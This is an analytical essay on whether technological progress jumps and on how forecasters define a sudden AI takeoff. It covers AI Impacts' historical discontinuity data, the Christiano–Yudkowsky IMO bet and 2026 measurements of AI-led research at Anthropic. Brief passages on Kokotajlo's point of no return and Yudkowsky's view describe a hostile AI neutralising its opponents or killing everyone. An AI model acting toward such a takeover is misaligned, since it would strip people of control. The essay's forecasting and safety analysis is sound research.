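All of this assumes that the analyst has already chosen a metric, but a single invention can affect many. AI Impacts lists eight for the cotton gin, a machine that removes the seeds from cotton. Five of them show how differently the same machine could score:

| Metric | Stage | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton the machine can gin per minute in a perfect laboratory | Capability | Little besides the design |
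| Cotton that users gin per day | Task performance | Breakdowns, skill, number of machines |
| Cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton | Effects | Wages, the price of the machine, the price of cotton |
| Number of injuries to workers | Effects | Training, hours, how many people do the work |
| Number of gins in use | Effects | Sales, patents, repairs |

A better machine could double the rate measured in the laboratory on the day its inventor finishes it, but still take twenty years to change the cost of cotton. It could also injure more people simply because more people use it.

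Eli Whitney's 1793 cotton gin has a reputation for transforming the industry. AI Impacts estimates that it was 10 to 25 years ahead of the earlier trend in pounds of cotton ginned per person per day. Two much less famous gins, from 1747 and 1788, appear to be more than a thousand years ahead on the same metric, but missing records could easily explain that. AI Impacts tentatively doubts that Whitney's gin was a large discontinuity in cost, though it may have been a moderate one. American cotton production was growing about as fast before Whitney's gin as after it, and people kept using other methods for at least sixty years.

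With so many metrics, one may show a jump by accident. If each of the eight had an independent 10 percent chance of appearing to jump because of bad data, there would be a 57 percent chance that at least one did.

Small changes in how a metric is worded can also greatly change the size of the jump. In 1889 the Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the earlier trend for the tallest structure *ever built*, but only 54 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure *then standing*. The first metric had barely risen since the pyramids, while the second could fall when a tower collapsed and rise again when someone built a replacement. Three cathedrals count as large discontinuities on a version of the second metric, although all three were shorter than earlier buildings.

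The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was 2,085 years ahead of the earlier trend for sending a 140-character message. But it took 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words. The cable may have been no progress for messages that long.

A metric can also contain a hidden cutoff. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was far ahead of the trend in crossing speed, which until then had depended on ships. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but none could count towards that trend until one could fly about 1,600 miles. The Wright brothers' Flyer of 1903 could do about 30 miles per hour, roughly the speed of the fastest liners six years later, so it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend if it had been able to cross the ocean. Someone who had plotted the speed and range of aeroplanes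 separately could have predicted the jump.

### What the search found

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reported results for 37 technological trends. Ten events each advanced at least one metric by more than a century of progress at once and clearly departed from the earlier trend. They include the Pyramid of Djoser, the *Great Eastern*, two Atlantic telegraph cables, the first nuclear weapons and a superconductor discovered in 1987. The project's main page, which counts 38 trends, lists another 53 events that were smaller or less clear.

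Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had at least one large robust discontinuity. Jumps this size account for about 14 percent of all the progress in the trends. They happened only about once per thousand years of a trend's history, but the rate is that low because some trends cover thousands of years in which very little happened.

The 32 percent probably overstates how often technologies jump, because the researchers were looking for jumps. They collected around ninety suggestions by asking on social media and offering a bounty, and they searched the internet for pictures of abrupt graphs. AI Impacts says its sample is probably heavily skewed towards large discontinuities, and its main page suggests using the results as a loose upper bound. There are smaller biases in the other direction. The researchers covered only part of the history of some trends, so they may have missed jumps,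 and they left out many suggestions because they couldn't find data.

Individual verdicts can change too. *Incomplete case studies of discontinuous progress*, from AI Impacts, listed the Haber process, the first energy-efficient way of making ammonia for fertiliser, as not substantially discontinuous. AI Impacts later withdrew that verdict while it looked into a problem with the data.

Comparing types of metric may be more useful than looking at the overall rate. AI Impacts separated features, such as ship size, from measures that approximate the purpose of the work, such as how well a treatment cures syphilis.

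| Type of metric | Trends | Discontinuities per trend | Share with a large discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of products | 16 | 4.6 | 69% |
| Technical features | 8 | 1.0 | 38% |
| Performance of products | 6 | 0.3 | 0% |
| All others | 8 | 0.6 | 13% |

This fits Christiano's expectation of smooth progress in whatever people are trying hard to improve, since few shipowners want size for its own sake. The *Great Eastern* ran at a loss for years, apparently without ever filling its holds. However, six trends are very few, and the people who suggested cases may have been more likely to think of giant ships and towers than of gradual improvements in medicine. That selection inflates the overall rate and could also inflate the difference between the table's rows, so I would treat the table as modest support for Christiano.

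### Nuclear weapons by weight, cost and effort

Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for gradualists to explain. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* measures an explosive's power by how many kilograms of TNT it takes to match one kilogram of it. This figure rose from roughly 0.5 to 2 over about a thousand years, then reached around 4,500 with early nuclear weapons.

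AI Impacts calculates that the bomb was about 7,000 years early on an exponential baseline, or more than 3,000 years early if one ignores the oldest figure for gunpowder. On a linear baseline of 1.5 units per thousand years, explosives would have needed about three million years to reach 4,500. The discontinuity is robust because the jump is large enough to count as one on either curve, even though its size in years depends heavily on which curve is used.

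The jump in explosive power came from the fuel. Grace (2015), in *What’s up with nuclear weapons?*, points out that the nuclear energy in a given mass is typically about a hundred thousand times the chemical energy. Even the weakest nuclear store holds about a thousand times as much energy as the strongest chemical one. AI Impacts therefore attributes the jump to this energy gap and not directly to the chain reaction. A reaction sustains itself once it reaches the critical point, which Fermi's team crossed in Chicago, but how much more powerful a nuclear bomb is than TNT depends on the energy gap.

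The cost of explosive power looks quite different. These are AI Impacts' estimates in roughly 2014 dollars:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Nuclear bomb, 1946, cost of building one more | $16,800 |
| Nuclear bomb, 1946, including the whole programme | $111,000 |
| Nuclear weapons in an American plan of 2013 | $400 |

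The first bombs were therefore no cheaper than TNT for the same explosive power, and eleven times as expensive if development costs are included. Nuclear weapons became much cheaper later. A gradualist would expect this lack of an early leap in value for money.

But the evidence is weak. The cost of building one more bomb comes from an anecdote about an admiral who asked a pilot before take-off whether he knew what his bomb had cost. The prices for conventional explosives leave out the rest of the bomb. AI Impacts also found no earlier series of prices, so it could not calculate a discontinuity. The data show no obvious leap in cost, but they don't establish that progress was smooth.

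Cost per ton of explosive also leaves out the cost of planes and crews, some of which are lost on every raid. If a bomber carries ten tons, an air force needs 2,000 flights to deliver 20,000 tons of TNT, but only one to deliver a nuclear bomb of the same power. Power per weight therefore matters to an air force, and the cost of destroying a city might have fallen sharply in 1945 even if the cost of explosive power did not. I don't know of anyone who has calculated it.

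Plotting the bomb against research effort would probably make the jump smaller. The Manhattan Project cost between $20 billion and $26 billion in 2014 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. About 90 percent of that paid for factories and for producing the nuclear material, so most of this "effort" was industrial construction. Without a record of earlier spending, no one can draw the graph. But extra effort can explain only part of the jump, because the gap between chemical and nuclear explosives comes from physics, and no amount of spending on chemical explosives would have closed it.

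The expense may also help explain why the first bombs were so effective. Engineers usually build a poor prototype and improve it. The first laser was cheap to build and had little practical use, even though the laser's physical advantage over earlier lamps was arguably as great as the bomb's over TNT. The Manhattan Project had very little nuclear material and was working in wartime, so its engineers solved many practical problems before they tested a bomb. If this explanation is right, a sudden effect is more likely when early attempts are too expensive to waste. AI developers can try most ideas on small, cheap models, which makes AI more like the laser, except when an idea works only at the largest scale.

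### A sample that was not looking for jumps

One way to avoid the selection problem is to choose the technologies before looking for jumps. Nuño Sempere (2020), in *Added techprior database*, recorded his judgements on 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, including condoms, roller coasters and perpetual motion machines. He thought 19 plausibly had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. He called the discontinuity big for 12 technologies, or 24 percent of the sample.

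Wikipedia's editors presumably didn't choose technologies for their jumps, so this is a fairer sample. But Sempere mostly read encyclopedia articles and used his judgement instead of calculating anything. His entry for petroleum, for example, says that people had used it since ancient times but that it took off around 1850. AI Impacts had already investigated eight of the technologies and found large, robust discontinuities in three, whereas Sempere listed seven of the eight as plausibly having big ones. He guessed that about a third of his 12 would survive closer study, which would leave four in 50.

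Rohin Shah replied in the comments on the discussion published by Christiano and colleagues. He accepted 24 percent as a reasonable chance that a field will have a big discontinuity at some point. But he pointed out that this is much higher than the chance of one at a particular moment, such as when AI first reaches roughly human level. (Whether such rates tell us anything about AI is the question he had already debated with Bensinger.)

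Shah then went through the big cases and asked what had jumped. For petroleum, it seemed to be the amount people used. He expects this kind of jump whenever a better technology replaces a worse one, and nobody was trying to maximise petroleum use for its own sake. He wanted to know whether something like people's ability to heat their homes or travel long distances had jumped too. A household that switched from another fuel to petroleum might be only slightly warmer, even if petroleum sales rose a hundredfold.

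Shah made similar distinctions elsewhere. He thought it unsurprising that Henry Ford suddenly made cars much faster, because cars had only just become worth selling and few people had tried to make them quickly. He thought wartime radar improved rapidly because governments put enormous effort into it. But he accepted nuclear weapons and the printing press as relevant cases, and thought aluminium was probably one too.

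The distinction between petroleum and heating is a good one, but the jump in petroleum still matters. A change that households barely noticed could ruin a coal merchant or a government with no oil wells. Shah's test is the right way to judge whether technology suddenly helped people do what they wanted, but not whether power or income suddenly moved between groups. He also says he knew very little about most of these fields, and neither man had data on home heating. Their disagreement about petroleum is therefore mostly about which metric matters, and a history of heating costs might settle the rest.

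### Choosing the metric after the fact

Shah's reply also shows why critics distrust this kind of argument. If a technology jumps, a gradualist can say that it started from zero, that nobody was trying to improve that metric, or that people suddenly spent more. Each answer may be correct, but together they could explain away almost any jump.

In Christiano and colleagues, Yudkowsky compares finding smooth curves in hindsight to claiming that a coin always lands heads on "Heady" occasions, which are identified partly by checking how the coin landed. Other critics share his complaint and add that a future historian could call even an overnight takeoff continuous, since each version of the AI would be only slightly better than the one before. They see the cost of nuclear explosives as a typical example, because nobody would have thought to plot it if the obvious metric had not jumped.

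The charge is partly fair. Shah himself has some sympathy with it for radio, where AI Impacts fitted a double exponential, a curve whose growth rate grows exponentially. He says he would definitely not have chosen that curve before seeing the data. The same objection applies to the hyperbola for ship sizes.

The criticism fails against the investigation as a whole, though. Researchers who wanted smooth curves would not have reported 88 discontinuities, and AI Impacts' freedom to choose metrics mostly made jumps easier to find. It also uses linear or exponential curves by default, which limits how far an analyst can adjust a baseline to get a particular result. The cost metric for explosives is also independently justified, because a theory about what buyers want predicts smoother progress in value for money than in power per kilogram.

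People who want to find jumps have the same freedom. They can choose short telegraph messages over long ones, or the tallest structure ever built over the tallest one standing. AI Impacts suggests a check: if a new ability matters, some broader quantity that people were already measuring should jump too, such as how well someone can turn resources into profit. The Paris Gun of 1918 fails this check. It fired shells to a height 227 years ahead of the trend, but they were small and the gun could barely hit anything smaller than a city. Nuclear weapons pass if the broader quantity is how much one aircraft can destroy, but may fail if it is explosive power per dollar. The analyst therefore still has to say which quantity counts and why.

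It also helps to calculate the jump with several reasonable baselines and report all the results. For explosive power per weight, the results range from about 3,000 years to millions of years, so the verdict doesn't depend on the choice of trend. The metric that reached 820 was 17, 72 or 105 years early, depending on the curve and the starting date, so reporting only the 105-year figure would mostly reflect the choice of baseline rather than the technology.

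## How forecasters have defined a sudden takeoff

Forecasters have tried several ways to define "sudden takeoff" so that they can check whether one has happened. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined takeoff speeds by duration alone. As AI Impacts summarises his terms, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. But people who use these terms rarely specify which events begin and end a takeoff. Someone who starts timing at the first useful chatbot could measure a takeoff as ten years longer than someone who starts at the first AI that can run a laboratory. Most later definitions try to specify the start and the end.

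### Christiano's output test

In *Takeoff speeds*, published in February 2018, Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles in a single year. He adds that an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling.

An economy that grows by 3 percent a year doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent. The test therefore separates a world that spends some years growing several times faster than today from one that goes almost directly from ordinary growth to an explosion. Hyperbolic growth counts as slow because a four-year doubling is followed by a two-year doubling and then a one-year doubling.

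For the test to work, "before" must mean that the four years are over when the fast year begins. If the two intervals could overlap, a takeoff in which output is flat for a decade and then doubles overnight would count as slow, because any four-year period that includes that night also contains a doubling.

Christiano later put the chance that output would double in one year without an earlier four-year doubling at about 30 percent, and the chance of something like the world Yudkowsky imagines at 10 to 20 percent. He had meant the threshold to describe something faster than anything in history, but someone pointed out that one long series of estimates contains two accelerations that were proportionally as abrupt, roughly when farming began. Christiano conceded the point, though he doubted the numbers.

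In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky replies that growth will stay at about 5 percent a year until everyone dies within seconds. If an AI consuming the solar system in a few days counts as the first one-year doubling of world output, he is confident that no four-year doubling will come before it. He thinks world output tends to return to its trend after a disturbance, but that an AGI building its own molecular machines could break the trend permanently. If he is right, the doubling test will correctly identify a sudden takeoff, but only after everyone has died.

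AI could also improve slowly and still fail the test. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that AI might have little effect on the economy until it is almost ready to transform it. A reply printed with that paper works out when this would happen if AI were a perfect substitute for people, so that total output is the sum of what people and AI produce. Suppose people's output stays at 1 and AI's output grows by the same factor every year.

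| Yearly growth factor of AI output | AI output when the first one-year doubling begins | Growth of total output over the previous four years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2 | 185% |
| 3 | 1 | 98% |
| 5 | 0.33 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.125 | 12% |

A slow takeoff needs at least 100 percent in the last column. Tripling falls just short of that, but a little ordinary growth in what people produce would close the gap, so the boundary is roughly a factor of three. AI's output follows a smooth exponential curve in every row. The test therefore measures how fast AI's share of the economy grows, and a fast takeoff by this test doesn't imply a discontinuity in the technology.

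World output also depends on how statisticians add up different goods. If AI makes half of a basket of goods ten times cheaper and doesn't change the price of the other half, the same money buys about 1.8 times as many baskets. If it makes the first half ten thousand times cheaper, the same money buys only about twice as many. An enormous technological change could therefore look modest in the statistics if some important goods, such as land or medical care, stayed expensive.

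### Kokotajlo's case against economic output

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argues that economic output is a poor measure of takeoff even if statisticians calculate it perfectly. He thinks forecasters should care most about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. That might come on the day a company deploys a dangerous system, or years earlier.

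Better AI would cause both faster economic growth and a point of no return, but the two might require different abilities and take different lengths of time to occur once those abilities exist. Companies might need several years to reorganise around an AI that could do most of their work, while a hostile AI would need only enough time to neutralise its opponents. In that case the point of no return would come before growth sped up, even if people had invented the economically useful systems earlier. Kokotajlo accepts that it could also come years after growth speeds up. He claims that anyone who expects the two to coincide has to show that both the abilities and the delays match.

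Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. World output was still roughly on the trend it had followed since antiquity, and its growth did not pick up much until around 1850. Someone watching only output would have missed one of the largest shifts of power in history. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on this comparison, and the conquests took long enough that people could see them happening. But the example shows that power can change hands on a huge scale while output grows normally.

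Christiano was not convinced when they discussed it. He expects companies to develop AI products much faster than they developed earlier products, so that each generation of systems can speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one exists. Their disagreement is partly about how quickly firms adopt technology, which economists can study now.

Kokotajlo would replace the output test with several questions about the period before the point of no return. He asks whether smaller failures give a warning, how varied the AI systems are, how aware people are of the risk, how widely power is spread, and how strange the world has already become. These questions are closer than a growth rate to what a government needs to know. But, as he admits, they have no precise criteria, so two people could disagree about the answers even in hindsight. He thinks it is better to work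 on making them precise than to adopt a precise definition of the wrong thing.

Another proposal also measures money, but looks at how much general AI systems earn before explosive growth begins. On the gradualist view, their revenue should reach tens of trillions of dollars a year by then. The proposal assumes that, on the opposing view, the figure is equally likely to fall anywhere between $10 million and $10 trillion on a logarithmic scale. Revenue in 2023, roughly guessed at $1 billion, had already passed two of the six factors of ten in that range. That left two thirds of the opposing view's probability, which favours gradualism by a factor of 3/2. At $100 billion, the factor would be 3.

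A critic objected that he had never made that prediction. He expects a jump from a different kind of AI, so he said his view implies nothing about how much today's language models will earn. The reply was that a claim about takeoff speed does imply that earlier systems won't transform the world first. That is correct, but the critic could still expect those systems to earn as much as the internet industry does. High revenue is evidence against him only if it exceeds what he expected, and he has to state that amount in advance.

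### Davidson's measure of ability

Davidson measures takeoff by what AI could do, so delays in the economy don't affect his measure. He defines takeoff as the time between AI that can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that can do all of them. He estimates that this will take about three years. According to Astral Codex Ten, he expects significantly superhuman AI within another year.

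"Can" here means that the AI is intelligent enough for the work. A company may still have to adapt the system to a particular job or, for plumbing, give it a robot body. If a country banned AI doctors for twenty years, a measure of adoption would show a slow takeoff in medicine, while Davidson's measure would still track how capable the technology became. His measure is therefore more useful than adoption for judging what AI developers could suddenly do, but less useful for predicting when a doctor might lose her job.

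To work out how long a takeoff would last, Davidson first estimates how much more *effective* computation (computation adjusted for better software) is needed to train human-level AI than AI that can do 20 percent of tasks. GPT-4 used about 10²⁴ operations, and an earlier study had put the median requirement for human-level AI at 10³⁵. The AI that can do 20 percent of tasks must be somewhere in between, and because AI at the time seemed far from that level, he narrowed the gap to at most nine factors of ten. His estimates range from one to nine and cluster around four. If effective computation grew tenfold every year, a gap of four factors of ten would take four years to cross, and AI that helps with research would shorten that.

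Critics can dispute the 20 percent point because nobody observes it directly. Astral Codex Ten left open whether the AI of 2023 had already reached it. An employer who tries an AI on a job and gives up may have found a limit of the system, or may have set it up badly. The economic weights also change. If AI makes translation almost free, translation's share of the economy may shrink, so forecasters have to decide which year's prices to use.

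Davidson's measure could show a discontinuity, since the interval between its two endpoints might last a week. But his model mostly rules one out, because he assumes that more effective computation brings steadily more ability. Yudkowsky's side thinks someone might find a new kind of AI that makes those calculations irrelevant. Both Yudkowsky's side and Christiano's could use the endpoints in Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* without accepting his estimate of three years.

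### Milestones in automated research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, concentrates on the work that could speed up AI itself. The model it published in December 2025 uses five milestones:

1. An automated coder can do all the coding at a leading AI project, replacing the coding staff.
2. A superhuman AI researcher can do all the research as well, so the project no longer needs human researchers.
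3. A superintelligent AI researcher beats the project's best human researcher by twice the margin by which that person beats the median one.
4. A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
5. An artificial superintelligence beats the best people by twice the margin by which they beat the median professional, again at virtually all cognitive tasks.

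A forecaster can then measure a takeoff as the time from the automated coder to superintelligence, or examine each interval between milestones separately, which is useful because the bottlenecks differ. A project with an automated coder might still need people to decide which experiments are worth running, so the first interval could be long and the next very short.

These definitions specify precisely which work AI has to take over, but outsiders would find it hard to check whether they had been met. A company might keep its programmers after it stopped needing them, or dismiss them too early. The third and fifth milestones also require a scale on which "twice the margin" means something, as it does in chess ratings, and AI research has no such scale.

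| Definition | Stage | Cutoff | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's durations | Not specified | Days, years or decades | Disagreement about when takeoff began |
| Christiano's output test | Effects | A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling | Loss of control while output is on trend |
| AI revenue before explosive growth | Effects | Roughly tens of trillions of dollars a year | A new kind of AI that has never been on sale |
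| Davidson's interval | Capability | 20% and 100% of cognitive tasks | Delays in adoption, and jumps within the interval |
| AI Futures milestones | Capability | From automated coder to superintelligence | Dangerous abilities that don't involve AI research |

The definitions in the table that measure time all use calendar time, and none of the five measures progress relative to effort. DeepMind's assumption of approximate continuity could therefore hold during a takeoff that is fast by all five definitions. Most of the definitions also lack a baseline trend. A three-year interval is short, but whether it is a discontinuity depends on how fast AI was improving beforehand. Christiano's test comes closest to including a baseline, since it compares the fastest growth with the growth just before it.

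### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky managed to agree on one question that would resolve within a few years. It concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest in which school students try to solve six very hard problems. After an exchange in November 2021, Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. They would bet on whether an AI built before the 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025 contest could win a gold medal in that contest under the usual time limits. Christiano put the probability below 8 percent and Yudkowsky put it above 16 percent.

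Christiano also put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem in one of those years below 4 percent. He counted problem 6 as the hardest, but would use problem 3 instead if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. He would have preferred to choose after seeing the problems, but thought it better to commit to a rule. One commenter warned that some problems that are hard for people are almost mechanical for a computer, and Christiano agreed that this could make his estimate too low.

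The stakes were credit for good forecasting. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(16/8) = 1 bit, because he had given that outcome twice the probability Christiano had. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit. After a gold medal, someone who took both forecasts at face value would double the weight they gave Yudkowsky relative to Christiano. Christiano later agreed that this was too much to ask of readers, since neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought very carefully about the question.

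Even these careful terms left room for disagreement. Yudkowsky had originally talked about the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, but the final wording required an AI built before the contest. On Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market about the bet, traders argued over whether a new model that solved the 2024 problems in early 2025 would count. Christiano replied that he would judge only by the 2025 contest, using an AI built before it, since a later AI might have been trained on the problems and their solutions.

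In July 2025 OpenAI and Google both announced gold-level results on the International Math Olympiad. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) presented Google's result, which the organisers had graded. According to Willison, in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, OpenAI's model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. A commenter on the bet reports that the market resolved to yes and that Christiano confirmed this. But neither company's system solved problem 6, which usually counts as the hardest under Christiano's rule, so their results gave no reason to think his 4 percent was too low.

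Yudkowsky therefore won the bet, but the bet was about timing. If a score starts at zero and rises by exactly 5 points a year, it reaches a medal cutoff of 35 after seven years. A forecaster who thought the score was rising by 3 points a year would expect the medal after nearly twelve years and be badly surprised, although the score never jumped. A forecaster can get a date wrong just by misjudging the slope or the cutoff. Someone could also correctly predict the date of a jump.

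Earlier scores make the 2025 IMO gold look less abrupt. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* notes that AlphaProof, a specialised Google system, had already solved four of the six problems in 2024. The 2025 systems solved five, which just met the cutoff for gold. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) adds that those five happened to be no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved, so the exam had almost no problems of intermediate difficulty.

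The step looks larger if we consider only general-purpose language models. Earlier in 2025, the best of them could solve two of six problems on a similar American contest. A few months later, general-purpose models from two companies solved five at the IMO. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* emphasises this shift from specialised to general methods and reports that traders on prediction markets had thought a gold that year unlikely. But comparing two different contests measures progress only roughly, and Epoch AI's point about the problems' difficulty applies here too.

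Christiano had said beforehand that losing the bet would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to about 50 percent, because a gold would suggest that engineering effort matters more than slow, smooth scaling. That is a large change, more than doubling the odds. Yet he also wrote that the bet had little bearing on whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had been investing in theorem proving and there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. These statements are hard to reconcile unless he thought a hard takeoff could come from something other than a jump in a crowded field. The second is the better guide to what the result shows about discontinuity, because a test of the gradualist view needs a crowded field with a trend.

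### "Slow", "fast", "smooth" and "sharp"

A takeoff that lasted three years by Davidson's measure would be moderate in Bostrom's terms. Many people in Christiano's camp would call it slow, though most other people would find it terrifyingly fast.

Some participants have asked others to stop using terms like "slow takeoff". One complained that people keep hearing it as a claim that advanced AI is far away. He suggested "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", because "continuous" and "discontinuous" have too many syllables for people to use reliably. Another participant thought he greatly overestimated how much the public cares about a blog's vocabulary. The first replied that keeping a familiar word wasn't worth confusing even a few policymakers.

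"Smooth" and "sharp" are better terms because neither implies a date or a duration, so a smooth takeoff can last six months and a sharp one can happen in 2070. But they still don't specify which stage of AI development is meant. In 2024 one participant said that the slow view had largely won the debate, since useful AI systems had arrived before any that could rapidly improve themselves. Others replied that the sharp view had always been about what happens once AI can do AI research, which had barely begun. One of them offered to bet that Christiano's output test would fail, because AI was improving much faster than its economic value was growing. Smooth early progress doesn't settle this dispute, because the first participant was describing AI's effects before automated research and the others were describing its capability afterward.

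### Fixing a question in advance

Without an agreed question, forecasters can end up explaining a result only after seeing it, as happened in a November 2021 argument about EfficientZero. This program learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play, and its average score was about 2.7 times the previous best. In Christiano and Yudkowsky (2021), Yudkowsky suggested that this might falsify Christiano's view, but he considered the ratio of scores meaningless and wanted to know how many frames the older program would have needed to do as well. Christiano agreed that frames were the natural unit, and they had an outside estimate of about four times as many. Christiano guessed that the previous two years had brought improvements of about fourfold and twofold, which made another fourfold gain unremarkable, and added that few people had been working on the problem. These points may be right,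 but he made them after seeing the result. He offered to predict future results instead.

Anyone writing such a question should settle seven things before the result is known:

1. Stage. The question should measure whatever would change someone's decision, early enough for them to act.
2. Metric. It needs a unit as well as a name, because a score and the number of frames needed to reach it can give different answers.
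3. Axis. Calendar time is the default. If the question uses effort, it also has to define how much effort an AI's work represents.
4. Baseline. The writer has to choose the years and the shape of the earlier trend.
5. Cutoff. It should be far enough from the trend that ordinary noise won't reach it.
6. Data source. One named publisher, one edition of the data and one deadline would have prevented most of the quarrel over "the end of 2025".
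7. Saturation. When the best systems answer nearly everything correctly, a test can no longer show how much better the next one is, so the question needs a rule for that case.

The two sides also need a question that resolves in time, and one about capability can resolve much sooner than one about economic growth. Christiano drafted a bet on growth, giving at least a 25 percent chance that growth would exceed 10 percent for four consecutive years before 2045, apparently because of automation. Four such years would raise output by at least 46 percent, well short of a doubling. But he explains in a comment on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

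Here is one that both sides could accept:

> Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2029, will any AI model enter Epoch AI's Capabilities Index at least two years ahead of the earlier trend?

| Item | Terms |
|---|---|
| Stage | Capability |
| Metric | The model's overall score on the index, which combines many benchmarks |
| Axis | Calendar time, by the model's release date |
| Baseline | A straight line fitted to record-setting scores from the previous three years |
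| Cutoff | Two years of progress above that line |
| Data source | A copy of Epoch AI's published scores saved 90 days after it adds the model |
| Saturation | No verdict if the best model scores above 95 percent on more than half of the benchmarks |

Suppose the line rises by 10 points a year and stands at 160 when a new model comes out. A score of 180 would be two years ahead of the line, which is enough to resolve the question to yes, but a score of 172 would be only 1.2 years ahead and would not. If later models improve by 20 points a year but none gets two years ahead of the updated line, the answer is still no, even though the slope has changed.

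Under the saturation rule, a saturated index gives no verdict, because counting it as a no would favour the gradualist. Both sides should like the question, the gradualist because the index averages many skills, so one odd result can't produce a yes, and Yudkowsky's side because it can be answered without waiting for regulators or customers. Yudkowsky's side could still object that their view is about the arrival of AGI and predicts little about the models before it. In that case, they should give nearly the same probability as the gradualist, and the answer would do little to support either side.

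Suppose instead that the gradualist says 5 percent and their opponent says 15 percent. A yes would favour the opponent by a factor of three, while a no would favour the gradualist by a factor of only about 1.12 (95/85). It would take ten independent questions like this one, all resolving to no, to offset a single yes.

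## Applying the steps to AI progress from 2024 to 2026

The period from 2024 to 2026 is a good one to judge because the way companies build AI changed in two ways, either of which could have caused a jump. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. By the summer of 2026, AI systems were doing a large part of the research at one leading laboratory, which is the feedback that Christiano and Yudkowsky had argued about. The measurements below are ordered from cognitive work to effects and use calendar time unless stated otherwise.

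### How much of the research AI does

The most detailed figures on cognitive work come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists three things for AI companies to publish, including how much AI research is done by AI.

Anthropic's index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in the work, to AL5, where AI does the work without any person involved. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and Anthropic says that Claude "leads" this work. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led less than 1 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. AI either led or collaborated closely with people in more than 90 percent of the work, and none of the work had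 reached AL5.

Anthropic made these measurements itself, using its own models to rate Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company admits that the field has no standard method and that AI systems are judging AI-generated work. A rater that always rates AI too highly would inflate both figures. If newer models overrate it more than older ones do, the rise is inflated too.

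Steady progress could produce the whole rise from 1 to 26 percent in six months, which looks like a jump because of where the cutoff between AL3 and AL4 falls. Suppose the difficulty of research tasks follows a bell curve, and Claude can lead every task below a certain difficulty. Going from 1 to 26 percent then takes an improvement of about 1.7 standard deviations. An equal improvement in the previous six months would have raised the share only from nearly zero to 1 percent. Another equal improvement would raise it from 26 to about 85 percent.

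The share also doesn't measure how much faster the research became. If the 26 percent of work that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Any further gain has to come from work that people still direct. One obstacle is that human review has become the constraint as Claude generates more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

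### Anthropic's test for a doubling

Anthropic has set a threshold for how much AI speeds up its research. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) describes it as the point where Anthropic's AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its AI development.

In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In September it still reported no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that the private version of the August report was less definite. It gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true speedup was more than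 twofold.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, read the private version and calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. If the cutoff is two, that result falls just short while 2.01 would meet it, but no one can measure research precisely enough to tell the two values apart.

METR also made its own measurement, which is newer than either of Anthropic's statements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November after eleven weeks of work at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic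 gave it free use of its models.

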